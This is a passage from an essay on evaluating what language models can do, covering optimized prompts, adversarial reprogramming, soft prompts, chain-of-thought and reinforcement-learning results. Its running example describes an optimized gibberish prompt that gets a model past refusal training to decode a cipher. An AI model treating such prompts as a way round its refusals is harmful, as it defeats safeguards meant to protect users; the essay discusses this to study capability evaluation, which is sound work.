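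The model could still sometimes try under natural prompts, despite the 10,000 refusals. If the true rate of attempts is p, the chance of seeing none in K independent tests is (1 − p)^K, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/K. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* derives its cutoff the same way. With 10,000 tests, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%, if their prompts are a fair sample of what users write. A rate just below that would still mean almost 300 attempts per million requests. The testers sampled only natural prompts, so their result is not evidence about how the model responds to the optimized one.

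Under the optimized prompt, the outputs pass the perturbation test if the answer changes with the message and stays the same when the testers reword the request around it. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards the three refusals, so the model succeeds in 95 of 97 attempts, or 98%. The string can't simply contain the answers, because the messages are new. The analyses then give these verdicts on whether the model can decode the cipher:

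| Analysis | If only natural prompts count | If the optimized prompt counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Simple conditional analysis: it would succeed if it tried | Yes | Yes |
| Simpler view: reliable success under some background conditions | No | Yes |
| Harding and Sharadin's definition | Unclear, because there are no attempts to judge | Yes |
| Their definition with availability as probability | No | Yes |

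The simple conditional analysis gives the same answer in both columns because it doesn't depend on how an attempt comes about. The 97 attempts are good evidence that the model succeeds when it tries, and the 10,000 refusals are no evidence against this. The analysis has the same fault here as in Larry's case, since it leaves out whatever prevents the attempt.

The other three analyses depend on which prompts count. Harding and Sharadin's definition allows any prompt, so its result is in the right-hand column. They would presumably say that the model kept its ability and that refusal training made the ability harder to elicit. This seems right about the model's general ability, setting aside the possibility that the string did some of the decoding. A model doesn't decode 95 new messages by luck, and this model's parameters were the same throughout.

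It is a poor description of what the model can do for an ordinary user. Harding and Sharadin have a narrower notion for that purpose, the abilities that a model has in a particular deployment. The evaluator holds fixed whatever users can't change, which for a commercial chatbot is usually everything except the prompt, and considers only inputs that the model could encounter in practice. Whether it could encounter the optimized prompt depends on who knows about it. If only the testers do, the deployed model arguably can't decode the cipher, but it can once one of them posts the prompt on a forum. Posting the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model gains at most a specific ability, as the tennis player does when someone hands her a racquet.

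## Whether an optimized prompt reveals an ability or supplies it

In the cipher example, the string of gibberish might have done some of the decoding. A prompt *reveals* an ability if it gets the model to use something already in its parameters, and *supplies* one if it contains what the model was missing. Suppose a student leaves half an exam blank because she didn't notice the last page. Telling her to turn over reveals what she knows, while giving her the answers supplies them. If she gets a sheet of formulas, her success is due partly to what she knows and partly to the sheet.

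The prompt "Add these numbers" only names the task, so if the sums are right, the model did the adding. If a prompt lists every test question with its answer, the model only has to copy. Many prompts are more like the sheet of formulas. For example, Jo's interview framework helped Claude notice what the trip to the car wash was for.

### Where the work gets done

Harding and Sharadin discuss this problem when they ask how to compare two models fairly. Different models do best under different prompts, so they recommend testing each model under the prompts that suit it, however peculiar. They recognize that someone could then rig the background conditions, for example with a prompt that contains the answers. They reply that only attempts at the task count, though they admit that telling attempts from copying can take careful testing.

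This reply deals with crude cheating, but the perturbation test only checks that the answer changes with the query and not with the wording. It doesn't show whether the model or the prompting strategy computes the answer. Harding and Sharadin let a prompting strategy be any function from queries to inputs, including one that turns the query (23, 34) into "What is 57 + 0?" and (24, 34) into "What is 58 + 0?" With this strategy, the model passes the test because its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes, even though whoever computed the prompts did the addition.

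Harding and Sharadin could require the same text around every query, but that text could be a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. The model could then pass the test by looking up each answer. Testing it on three-digit numbers would reveal this, but the claim was only that the model can add two-digit ones. Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin had memorized every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries, so they might accept the table as well. However, Kevin carries his memory with him, whereas the model loses the table when somebody changes the prompt.

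### How much twenty tokens can hold

A table of sums in a prompt is easy to spot. A string of gibberish might contain answers in a form that nobody recognizes, but its length limits how many it can contain. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty tokens can therefore carry at most about 312 bits.

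Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and somebody decided the correct answers by tossing a coin. The model can only guess. Each prompt still leads it to produce some list of 1,000 answers, and a few lists match the coin tosses unusually well by luck. There are about 2^312 prompts of 20 tokens, so the luckiest can do surprisingly well. If e is the proportion of wrong answers under the best prompt, then in principle e can be as low as the solution to this equation:

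1 − H(e) = 312 / 1,000, where H(e) = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

There are 2^1,000 possible lists of answers, and roughly 2^(1,000 × H(e)) of them have an error rate of at most e. A random list is therefore this good with a probability of about 2^(−1,000 × (1 − H(e))). Among 2^312 lists, we can expect to find one this good as long as 1,000 × (1 − H(e)) is at most 312. The smallest e that meets this condition is about 0.184, which is an accuracy of about 82%.

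On new questions, the same prompt gets 50%, because it contains nothing about coin tosses that played no part in choosing it. The longer the test used in the search, the less a lucky prompt can gain:

| Questions used in the search | Best possible accuracy on them | Expected accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 53% | 50% |

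These are upper limits. No search could try all 2^312 prompts, and one that tried a million at random would reach only about 58% on the 1,000 questions. A more efficient search would do better but couldn't exceed the limit, which depends only on the number of prompts.

To avoid being fooled, testers can use *held-out queries*, which play no part in the search for the prompt. The 100 new messages in the cipher example served this purpose. Jo's result lacks this check. It rests on one question about a car wash, so it doesn't show whether the framework also helps with similar puzzles.

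However, held-out queries don't rule out that the prompt supplies a *method*. Suppose the cipher replaces each letter with another. There are 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet, so the key takes about 88 bits, and six tokens can hold it. If the string contained the key, the model would decode new messages just as well as if it had already known the key. The ability in its parameters would then be applying a key, not decoding this cipher without one.

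The testers could try the same string on messages in another cipher of the same kind. If the model decoded those too, the key to the original cipher couldn't explain its success. If it failed, the test would be inconclusive, because the model might know the original cipher but not the new one.

### Reading digits with a network trained on photographs

The clearest experiments on supplying a method come from image recognition. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. They placed a small image in the middle of a large one and used automatic optimization to choose the pixels of the surrounding frame. They used the same frame for every image in a task and never changed the networks' parameters. They called this *adversarial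 reprogramming*.

The networks could only answer with ImageNet categories, so Elsayed and colleagues assigned the first ten to the ten possible answers. When the task was to count squares, for example, "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten. The networks counted correctly 97.6% to 99.99% of the time. With a different frame, they identified handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection with 95.0% to 97.5% accuracy, when guessing would get 10%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten categories, they got 58.6% to 69.1%.

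The frames were large enough to store the answers for the training images. In an image 299 pixels wide, the frame around a digit has about 266,000 adjustable numbers. Recording the correct digit for all 60,000 MNIST training images takes only about 200,000 bits, less than one bit per number. It therefore matters that the accuracies above for digits and color pictures are for test images not used in the optimization. On digits, one network scored 97.8% on the training images and 97.5% on the test images, so its frame wasn't a list of answers. On the color pictures, the same network's score fell from 73.1% to 69.1%, which suggests that a little of its training score came from quirks of the training images.

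Elsayed and colleagues' results on untrained networks bear on whether the trained networks could already read digits. They ran the same search on six networks with random parameters. Five reached accuracies of only 10% to 45%, and the sixth reached 93%. They concluded that the original training matters, but suggested that the random networks might have failed for a mundane reason, such as badly scaled parameters.

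Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, found that scaling was indeed much of the problem. The networks contain normalization layers, which rescale signals using averages that they record during training. In an untrained network with the usual settings, these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each network so that the layers had something to record, and then froze everything. This made a big difference for three of the four networks that appear in both studies:

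| Network | Trained on photographs | Untrained, usual settings | Untrained, normalization layers set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

The middle two columns come from Elsayed and colleagues, and the last from Englert and Lazić. The comparison is rough because Englert and Lazić, instead of framing the digit, blended it faintly into the optimized image.

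An untrained network has no hidden knowledge of digits for an optimized image to reveal. With such an image, it still identified about 90% of new digits in most cases, so passing a test on held-out queries doesn't show that an ability was already in the parameters. The knowledge came from the 60,000 labeled digits that Englert and Lazić used to optimize the image, in effect training the input instead of the network.

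They also worked out mathematically how this can happen in a simpler network with one layer of random units between input and output. For a task with two possible answers, some units push the output toward the right answer and others toward the wrong one. An optimized input can reduce the contribution of the unhelpful units and leave the rest alone. The expected accuracy can come as close to 100% as one likes if the input is large enough, the network has no more units than the input has values, and the task isn't too hard. The input therefore supplies the information about which of the network's units are useful.

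There are limits to what an input can supply. Englert and Lazić proved that if the simpler network trains for long enough on certain kinds of data, then for some new tasks no optimized input does much better than guessing. Elsayed and colleagues describe a more basic limit in purely linear models. There, the frame adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, whichever digit is in the middle, so it can make the model favor one answer but can't change how the model processes the digit.

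The natural control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the copy does nearly as well, the search probably supplied most of the ability. By that standard, training on photographs contributed rather little to reading digits. Reading digits is easy, though, and training might matter more for harder tasks. When Englert and Lazić repeated their experiment with pictures of clothing and with handwritten Japanese characters, accuracy was lower in several cases.

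### What a prefix can make a transformer do

An optimized picture frame is more like a soft prompt than a string of text, because a search can freely adjust the numbers in both. Suppose a language model represents each token as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. One soft-prompt token then has room for 65,536 bits, about 4,200 times as much as a token of text. The model can't use all of that, but the limit of 312 bits for 20 text tokens no longer applies. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a specially built network for which a fixed number of prompt tokens is enough to approximate continuous functions to any precision.

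Language models are mostly *transformers*, networks built around a mechanism called attention. At each position in the text, an attention head gives every available token a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%, and outputs the weighted average of what those tokens contribute. Placing a soft prompt, or *prefix*, before the text adds more tokens to the average. For a prefix of one token that receives weight α, the result is:

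new output = α × (the prefix's contribution) + (1 − α) × (the old output)

Suppose an attention head gives 60% of its weight to one word and 40% to another. If a prefix takes half the weight, the words get 30% and 20%. The ratio stays three to two, whatever the prefix contains. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argue on this basis that a prefix can't change the relative attention among the words of the text, and can only bias the head's output. Full fine-tuning isn't limited this way, because it can change how the head computes the weights.

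If this were a complete account of what a prefix can do, a prefix could bring out skills that rely on the model's existing patterns of attention, but it couldn't teach a task that needs new ones. Success under a soft prompt would then usually show that the model already had the ability.

But the argument is about a single layer whose input is otherwise the same. A prefix changes that layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so relative attention can change in later layers. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly alter attention patterns in large language models, especially when the prefixes are longer. This doesn't necessarily contradict Petrov and colleagues, since a prefix that takes half the attention weight changes the overall pattern without changing the ratios among the other tokens. The prefixes still performed badly in those experiments, which suggests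 that something else limited their performance.

Other theorems seem to show that prompts can do much more. Petrov et al. (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. But these theorems concern transformers whose parameters were chosen to make the proof work, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to produce such parameters. The transformer in the second theorem is like a general-purpose computer that can run an accounting program. We wouldn't say the computer could do the accounts before someone had installed the program.

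Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, avoid choosing the parameters. They prove that a transformer with one attention layer and random, untrained parameters can approximate any function in a broad class, provided that it receives a suitable soft prompt. Their proof shows how to build the prompt. It starts from n examples, each consisting of an input xᵢ and the function's value there, yᵢ, and makes the attention layer calculate approximately this:

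estimate at x = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The estimate is a weighted average of the examples' values. Nearby examples count for more, and h sets how quickly their weight falls with distance. Suppose one example has a value of 10 at x = 1 and another has a value of 30 at x = 3. If h is 1 and the query is x = 1.5, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.32, and the estimate is 15.4. If the function is a straight line, the true value is 15.

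More examples give a better estimate but require a longer prompt. For a reasonably smooth function of one variable, making the prompt eight times as long cuts Hsu and Lai's bound on the error to about a quarter. With ten variables, making the prompt 64 times as long only halves the bound.

The same soft prompt works for every query, including new ones, and the answers change correctly with the query, so it would pass both the perturbation test and a test on held-out queries. But the transformer is random, and all the information about the function is in the prompt. If a long enough soft prompt can do this for a random network, the mere existence of a soft prompt that produces some behavior is weak evidence that the model already had the ability.

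This also makes it harder to interpret solved examples in ordinary prompts. Harding and Sharadin treat them as a way of getting the model to attempt the right task, which is plausible when a prompt gives three solved sums and then a fourth to solve. But if a prompt contains 1,000 examples of an unfamiliar task, the model may be estimating new answers from those of the most similar examples.

### What soft prompts do in practice

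A proof that a prompt exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) observes that the guarantees for prefixes don't imply that those prefixes can be learned in practice. Experiments with trained networks have also had more modest results.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a network that had learned to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, all equally likely. The new task was to predict coins of only two kinds, for example those that come up heads 20% of the time and those that come up heads 80% of the time. A prompt made of ordinary tosses can't adapt the network perfectly, because seeing more tosses narrows its estimate around a single bias. No series of tosses would restrict that estimate to either 20% or 80% and rule out everything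 in between.

A soft prompt consistently improved the predictions but never got past the limit, even though a soft prompt doesn't have to imitate a series of tosses. Fine-tuning gave the researchers more freedom to adapt the network. The soft prompt seems to have worked mainly by drawing on expectations the network had already learned, which is close to revealing an ability.

The position of the adjustable numbers also matters. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found that adjusting vectors only at a language model's input did significantly worse than adjusting prefixes in every layer. Text is weaker still, because text prompts correspond to only a minority of the possible series of input vectors.

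Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, sensibly prefers to test models with soft prompts that change only the input, because methods that alter a model's internal operation might introduce new capabilities. But Hsu and Lai's theorem implies that enough input vectors can also introduce new capabilities. A few soft-prompt tokens that work on a trained model and fail on an untrained copy are much better evidence of an ability than a few thousand that work on both.

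### Prompts nobody can read

A prompt that looks like gibberish may only be an unfamiliar way of naming the task. Melamed and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from readable prompts and searched for other strings that made a model about as likely to give the responses it typically gave to the originals. They found strings that people can't understand but that have much the same effect, and some of these also worked on other models.

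*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) suggests that models handle such strings by filtering out the noise and inferring a meaning from the words that remain. If so, such a string would be no more mysterious than a badly garbled phone message that a friend can still understand.

A prompt's being unreadable isn't evidence that it supplies an ability. If a gibberish string has the same effect as "translate this into French", it reveals whatever the plain request reveals. A string that also works on other models is stronger evidence of an existing ability, because it is less likely to depend on an accident of one model's parameters. This doesn't settle the matter, since clear instructions would also work on many models, and instructions can supply a method.

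Chaudhary (2026) found in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* that optimized prompts can also suppress performance, so a low score under one is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability.

No readable prompt works on the model that refuses to decode the cipher, so the testers can't compare the optimized prompt with a plain request to the same model. They could instead make the plain request to the version from before the refusal training, whose parameters are probably very similar. If that version decodes the messages, the later model very likely kept the ability, and the optimized prompt only had to get it to start decoding. If the earlier version can't decode them, the testers should suspect that the optimized prompt contains the key.

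## Language models that elicit abilities by reasoning before they answer

A search program found the optimized prompt in the cipher example, and Jo wrote the framework that helped Claude with the car wash. A language model can also write the helpful text itself. Each token it produces becomes part of its input, so the text it writes before answering may make the right answer likely. This is the simplest kind of *self-elicitation*, in which a model brings out its own ability through text, prompts or procedures it produces. More elaborate kinds include models rewriting their own prompts or calling tools.

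Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*. Two things determine how much it helps: how often the model writes one, and how much better its answers are when it does:

P(correct) = P(reasons) × P(correct if it reasons) + P(doesn't reason) × P(correct if it doesn't)

Suppose a model reasons through a certain kind of problem only 2% of the time. It is right 90% of the time when it reasons and 10% of the time when it answers directly, so its overall accuracy is 11.6%. A cue that made it reason 95% of the time would raise its accuracy to 86% without making its reasoning better.

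### One added sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed how much effect a cue of this kind can have. They put the words "Let's think step by step" after each question and had OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, continue the text. Then they gave the model the question, the reasoning it had written and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the answer from what it wrote next.

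On MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school math problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Google's PaLM improved by similar amounts. Kojima and colleagues also tried other texts on MultiArith:

| Text after the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
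| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| No cue | 17.7% |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

The second row is good evidence that the cue reveals an ability. A word and a comma make a list of steps the natural continuation, but they can't contain a method for solving arithmetic problems. Eight solved examples without reasoning were far less effective, at 33.8%. Eight examples with the reasoning written out reached 93.0%, so seeing how to solve the problems still helped the model.

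The cue made little difference on two sets of one-step problems, and it didn't raise scores on commonsense questions. It also did little for small models, which suggests they had less ability to reveal.

### Less likely first words

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, dropped the cue and gave models only the question, in a plain question-and-answer format. They took the ten most probable first tokens of the answer and had the model continue from each, using the most probable token at every step.

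In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. The most probable first token led Google's PaLM-2 Large straight to the wrong answer, $60. The tenth most probable led to a paragraph that began "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses" and ended with the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten answers without knowing which was right, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence:

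Δ = the average, over the tokens of the answer, of p(most probable token) − p(second most probable token)

On the question about Kylar's glasses, the model's confidence in its answer, Δ, was 0.029 when it answered directly and 0.994 when it reasoned first. In a hand check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the most confident of the ten outputs contained a chain of thought 88% of the time. Choosing the most confident output raised PaLM-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt instead raised it to 75.1%.

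So PaLM-2 had some tendency to reason with no cue, but it was weak. Drawing ten outputs at random and taking the most common answer reached only 40.6% accuracy. Wang and Zhou's software forced the unlikely first token and then chose which output to use. The sampling procedure is a background condition, like the prompt, so the model still had outside help.

The method also worked less well on longer problems. When the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up, accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that correct reasoning became hard to find once a problem took three or more steps, and they think that solved examples partly *teach* the model a procedure for such tasks.

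### Models that reason by default

Developers now train models to reason without being prompted to. According to *DoubtLess* (2026), a reasoning model writes a chain of thought between two special markers and then gives its answer.

One common training method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded solutions more probable. No person has to write out the reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in the Chinese company DeepSeek's version, reasoning behaviors arise during training without anyone programming them.

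A widely used algorithm called GRPO compares each solution's reward, rᵢ, with the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, A is about 1.73 for each correct one and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, no solution scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, all eight solutions will be wrong more than 99% of the time.

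This arithmetic is one reason to suspect that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning that the model already produces occasionally. Researchers have debated this since 2025.

### Success in k attempts

The main measure in the dispute is *pass@k*, the proportion of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, researchers generate n outputs, count the c correct ones and use this estimate:

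pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. With two correct outputs out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Training can raise a model's pass@k at k = 1 and lower it at a large k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts before training, and afterwards solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

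Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained versions did better on single attempts, but the originals usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and tested it on competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

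| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems. The original model solved 23 of them at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model's ability sets the limit for the trained one.

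Lucky guesses are a serious concern with so many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked at random would have a 64% chance of answering a problem correctly at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding an unclear case. The results were similar for programming, where guessing is hardly possible because a program has to pass a series of tests.

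The claim that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is less secure than the claim that training doesn't widen that range much. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on MATH500, an easier set of problems, all six resulting models scored 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points higher than the original at 256 attempts. They also left open whether much more training would change the result.

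Training can add abilities when a model learns from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its scores stayed well above those of the same model before that training at every k.

A high pass@k at a large k, such as 256, shows that success is possible, but Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires reliable success. Mandelkern's child, who hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws, has a pass@1000 of 63%, yet she can't hit it reliably. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, a model that used to solve a problem in 5% of attempts and now solves it in 90% has become able to solve it. The original model could also count as reliable if the background conditions included 256 attempts and a program to pick out the right one, but for many tasks nobody has such a program.

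### Replies and later work

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to the measure, arguing that this kind of training promotes correct reasoning as well as correct answers. It proposes a variant, CoT-Pass@K, to distinguish the two. The objection matters most where a model can easily guess the answer, and less for the programming results or for the GSM8K problems on which the original model's reasoning was nearly always sound.

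Another reply is that pass@k misses new combinations of old skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 36, one solution is (5 + 7) × 3. They recorded the structure of each solution and found that trained models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, as well as structures absent from their training, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

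Results from other experiments conflict on how far this extends. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning almost always failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests one reason for the disagreement. Its problems link several calculations, each using the result of the one before. If a model had already seen examples with two linked calculations, reinforcement learning improved its performance on problems with three to five. If it had seen only separate calculations, the same training didn't help at all. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine separate skills.

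Training on combined problems seems to help with longer combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters scored 40.3% on problems with three linked parts after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 69.4% after training that included two-part problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined problems also improves the individual skills. But the *Composition-RL* scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the model could already solve the longer problems occasionally.

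*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts pass@k as the test of whether training has extended what a model can do. Training meets this test if the model can now solve problems that the original model never solved in the same number of attempts. The paper attributes the usual failure to a gap in the training signal, since every attempt fails on the problems that most need new reasoning. It argues that a curriculum can get past this limit by putting easier problems first, so that the model no longer fails every time when it reaches a hard one.

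Meanwhile, the models researchers start from have changed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that some recent base models, which haven't been through the final stages of training, solve difficult problems without any examples, though successes can be rare. It also mentions a base model whose training included a reasoning stage. If a base model was trained this way, finding a line of reasoning in it no longer shows that the reasoning came from ordinary text.

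On this evidence, most of the improvement that Yue and colleagues measured came from making rare successes common. The experiments on combining skills show that reinforcement learning can also produce kinds of solutions that the model hadn't trained on, at least when the model has some experience of combining skills.

### Better sampling instead of training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good reasoning more frequent, a better way of sampling from the original model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with a method called *power sampling*. It draws texts approximately in proportion to p(x)^4, where p(x) is the probability the original model gives to the whole text x. This strongly favors texts that were already likely.

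Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which works on one token at a time. In a simple example with a power of 2, one opening leads to a single text with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three texts with a probability of 20% each. Power sampling squares the probabilities of whole texts, which gives the first opening a weight of 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.04, or 0.12. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities of the openings, which gives 0.16 and 0.36. Power sampling therefore gives more weight to the opening with one very likely continuation, while a low temperature gives more weight to the one with several less likely continuations.

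Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program has the model write 192 tokens, picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps the new version or the old one, depending largely on which the model makes more probable. It repeats this ten times before moving on to the next 192 tokens. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

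| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, without changing the model's parameters or checking any answers. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that the model already had much of the ability before reinforcement learning. However, a low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH500.

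Power sampling's largest lead over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points, was on HumanEval with a different model, Phi-3.5-mini. Part of that lead came from reinforcement learning lowering Phi's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Others have since developed the method, including a version in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) guided by the model's uncertainty.

### Stored ability or extra computation

A chain of thought also gives a model more computation. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, say 32, so a model that answers immediately has only 32 layers to work out how its answer begins. If it writes 100 tokens first, each can build on the ones before it, and the calculation can run through thousands of layers in sequence.

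Guhao Feng and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this idea in 2023. Assuming a standard conjecture about computational complexity, they showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly answer ever longer arithmetic problems unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. They also showed that a transformer of constant size can solve these problems if it writes out the steps. Like the theorems about prompts, this second result relies on specially chosen parameters, so it doesn't establish how much of a real model's improvement comes from the extra computation.

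Extra computation from writing more text doesn't seem to fully explain why reasoning helps. Kojima and colleagues found that an instruction to count the letter "a" didn't help, though they didn't match the lengths of the outputs. Karan and Du provide better evidence. On MATH500, the original model's responses averaged 600 tokens and those of the model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 671. A 12% increase in length is unlikely to explain a rise in accuracy from 49.6% to 78.5%, so the trained model seems to have written better reasoning.

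Power sampling's final responses were about as long, at 679 tokens, but the program generated almost nine times as many tokens to produce them. It discarded most of those tokens, so the extra computation went into searching for a good response rather than writing a longer one.

The two explanations can also both be true. Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 whether celebrities were born in an even or an odd year. When it answered directly, it got 57% right, barely better than chance. When their method found outputs that gave the year first, such as 1964 for Nicolas Cage, accuracy rose to 95%. The model had stored the years and could tell even numbers from odd ones, but it needed to write the year down before it could reliably use both.

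If a model does need the extra steps, that hardly counts against its ability. We say that someone can multiply four-digit numbers even if she needs a pencil. A developer who limited the model to one-word answers would deprive it of a specific ability, just as taking away her pencil would deprive her of one.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't ensure that its written steps play a part in producing them. If they don't, the text before the answer might look like self-elicitation without being it.

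### Getting started

PaLM-2's difficulty with Kylar's glasses, like Larry's with the candy, was only in getting started. After a different first token, it solved the problem.

PaLM-2's direct answer of $60 was presumably a failed attempt to solve the problem, so this isn't quite a Lehrer case for solving it. It is closer to a Lehrer case for *working through* the problem, which PaLM-2 would have done successfully if it had started. The act conditional analysis counts PaLM-2 as able to solve the problem as long as working through it is an available action. If availability is a probability, as Harding and Sharadin propose, it was apparently low when PaLM-2 received only the question.

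For a model that reasons by default, this probability is close to 100%. If its reasoning usually leads to the right answer, it isn't a Lehrer case for that task, because it takes the first step itself, without needing anyone to supply a cue. It doesn't matter that reinforcement learning gave it the habit, just as Larry would be able to take a red candy if a therapist cured him of his aversion. But his cure wouldn't show that he had been able to take one before, and a trained model's success doesn't show that the model could solve the problem unaided before training.

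A model that needs someone else's cue to work through a problem may be a Lehrer case, depending on how rarely it starts without one. PaLM-2 would occasionally have begun the right paragraph by chance, so it is closer to the version of Larry whose aversion to the candy lapses once in ten thousand moments than to the Larry who never reaches for it. The comparison by Yue and colleagues can't be used to estimate how often the original models would have started reasoning unasked, because one of its main prompts for mathematics told them to reason step by step.

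Reasoning by default removes the obstacle only for tasks the model then attempts. The model that refuses to decode the cipher might reason at length about each request and still decline, so it would remain a Lehrer case for decoding.

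## Language models that write their own prompts and use scaffolds

A person wrote "Let's think step by step", but a language model can also look for a cue of its own if a program runs it through a loop like this:

1. The model proposes several instructions for a task.
2. The program adds each instruction to some sample queries, has the model answer them and counts the correct answers.
3. The program shows the model the best instructions so far, with their scores, and asks for better ones.
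4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it runs out of budget, then returns the instruction with the best score.

### "Break this down"

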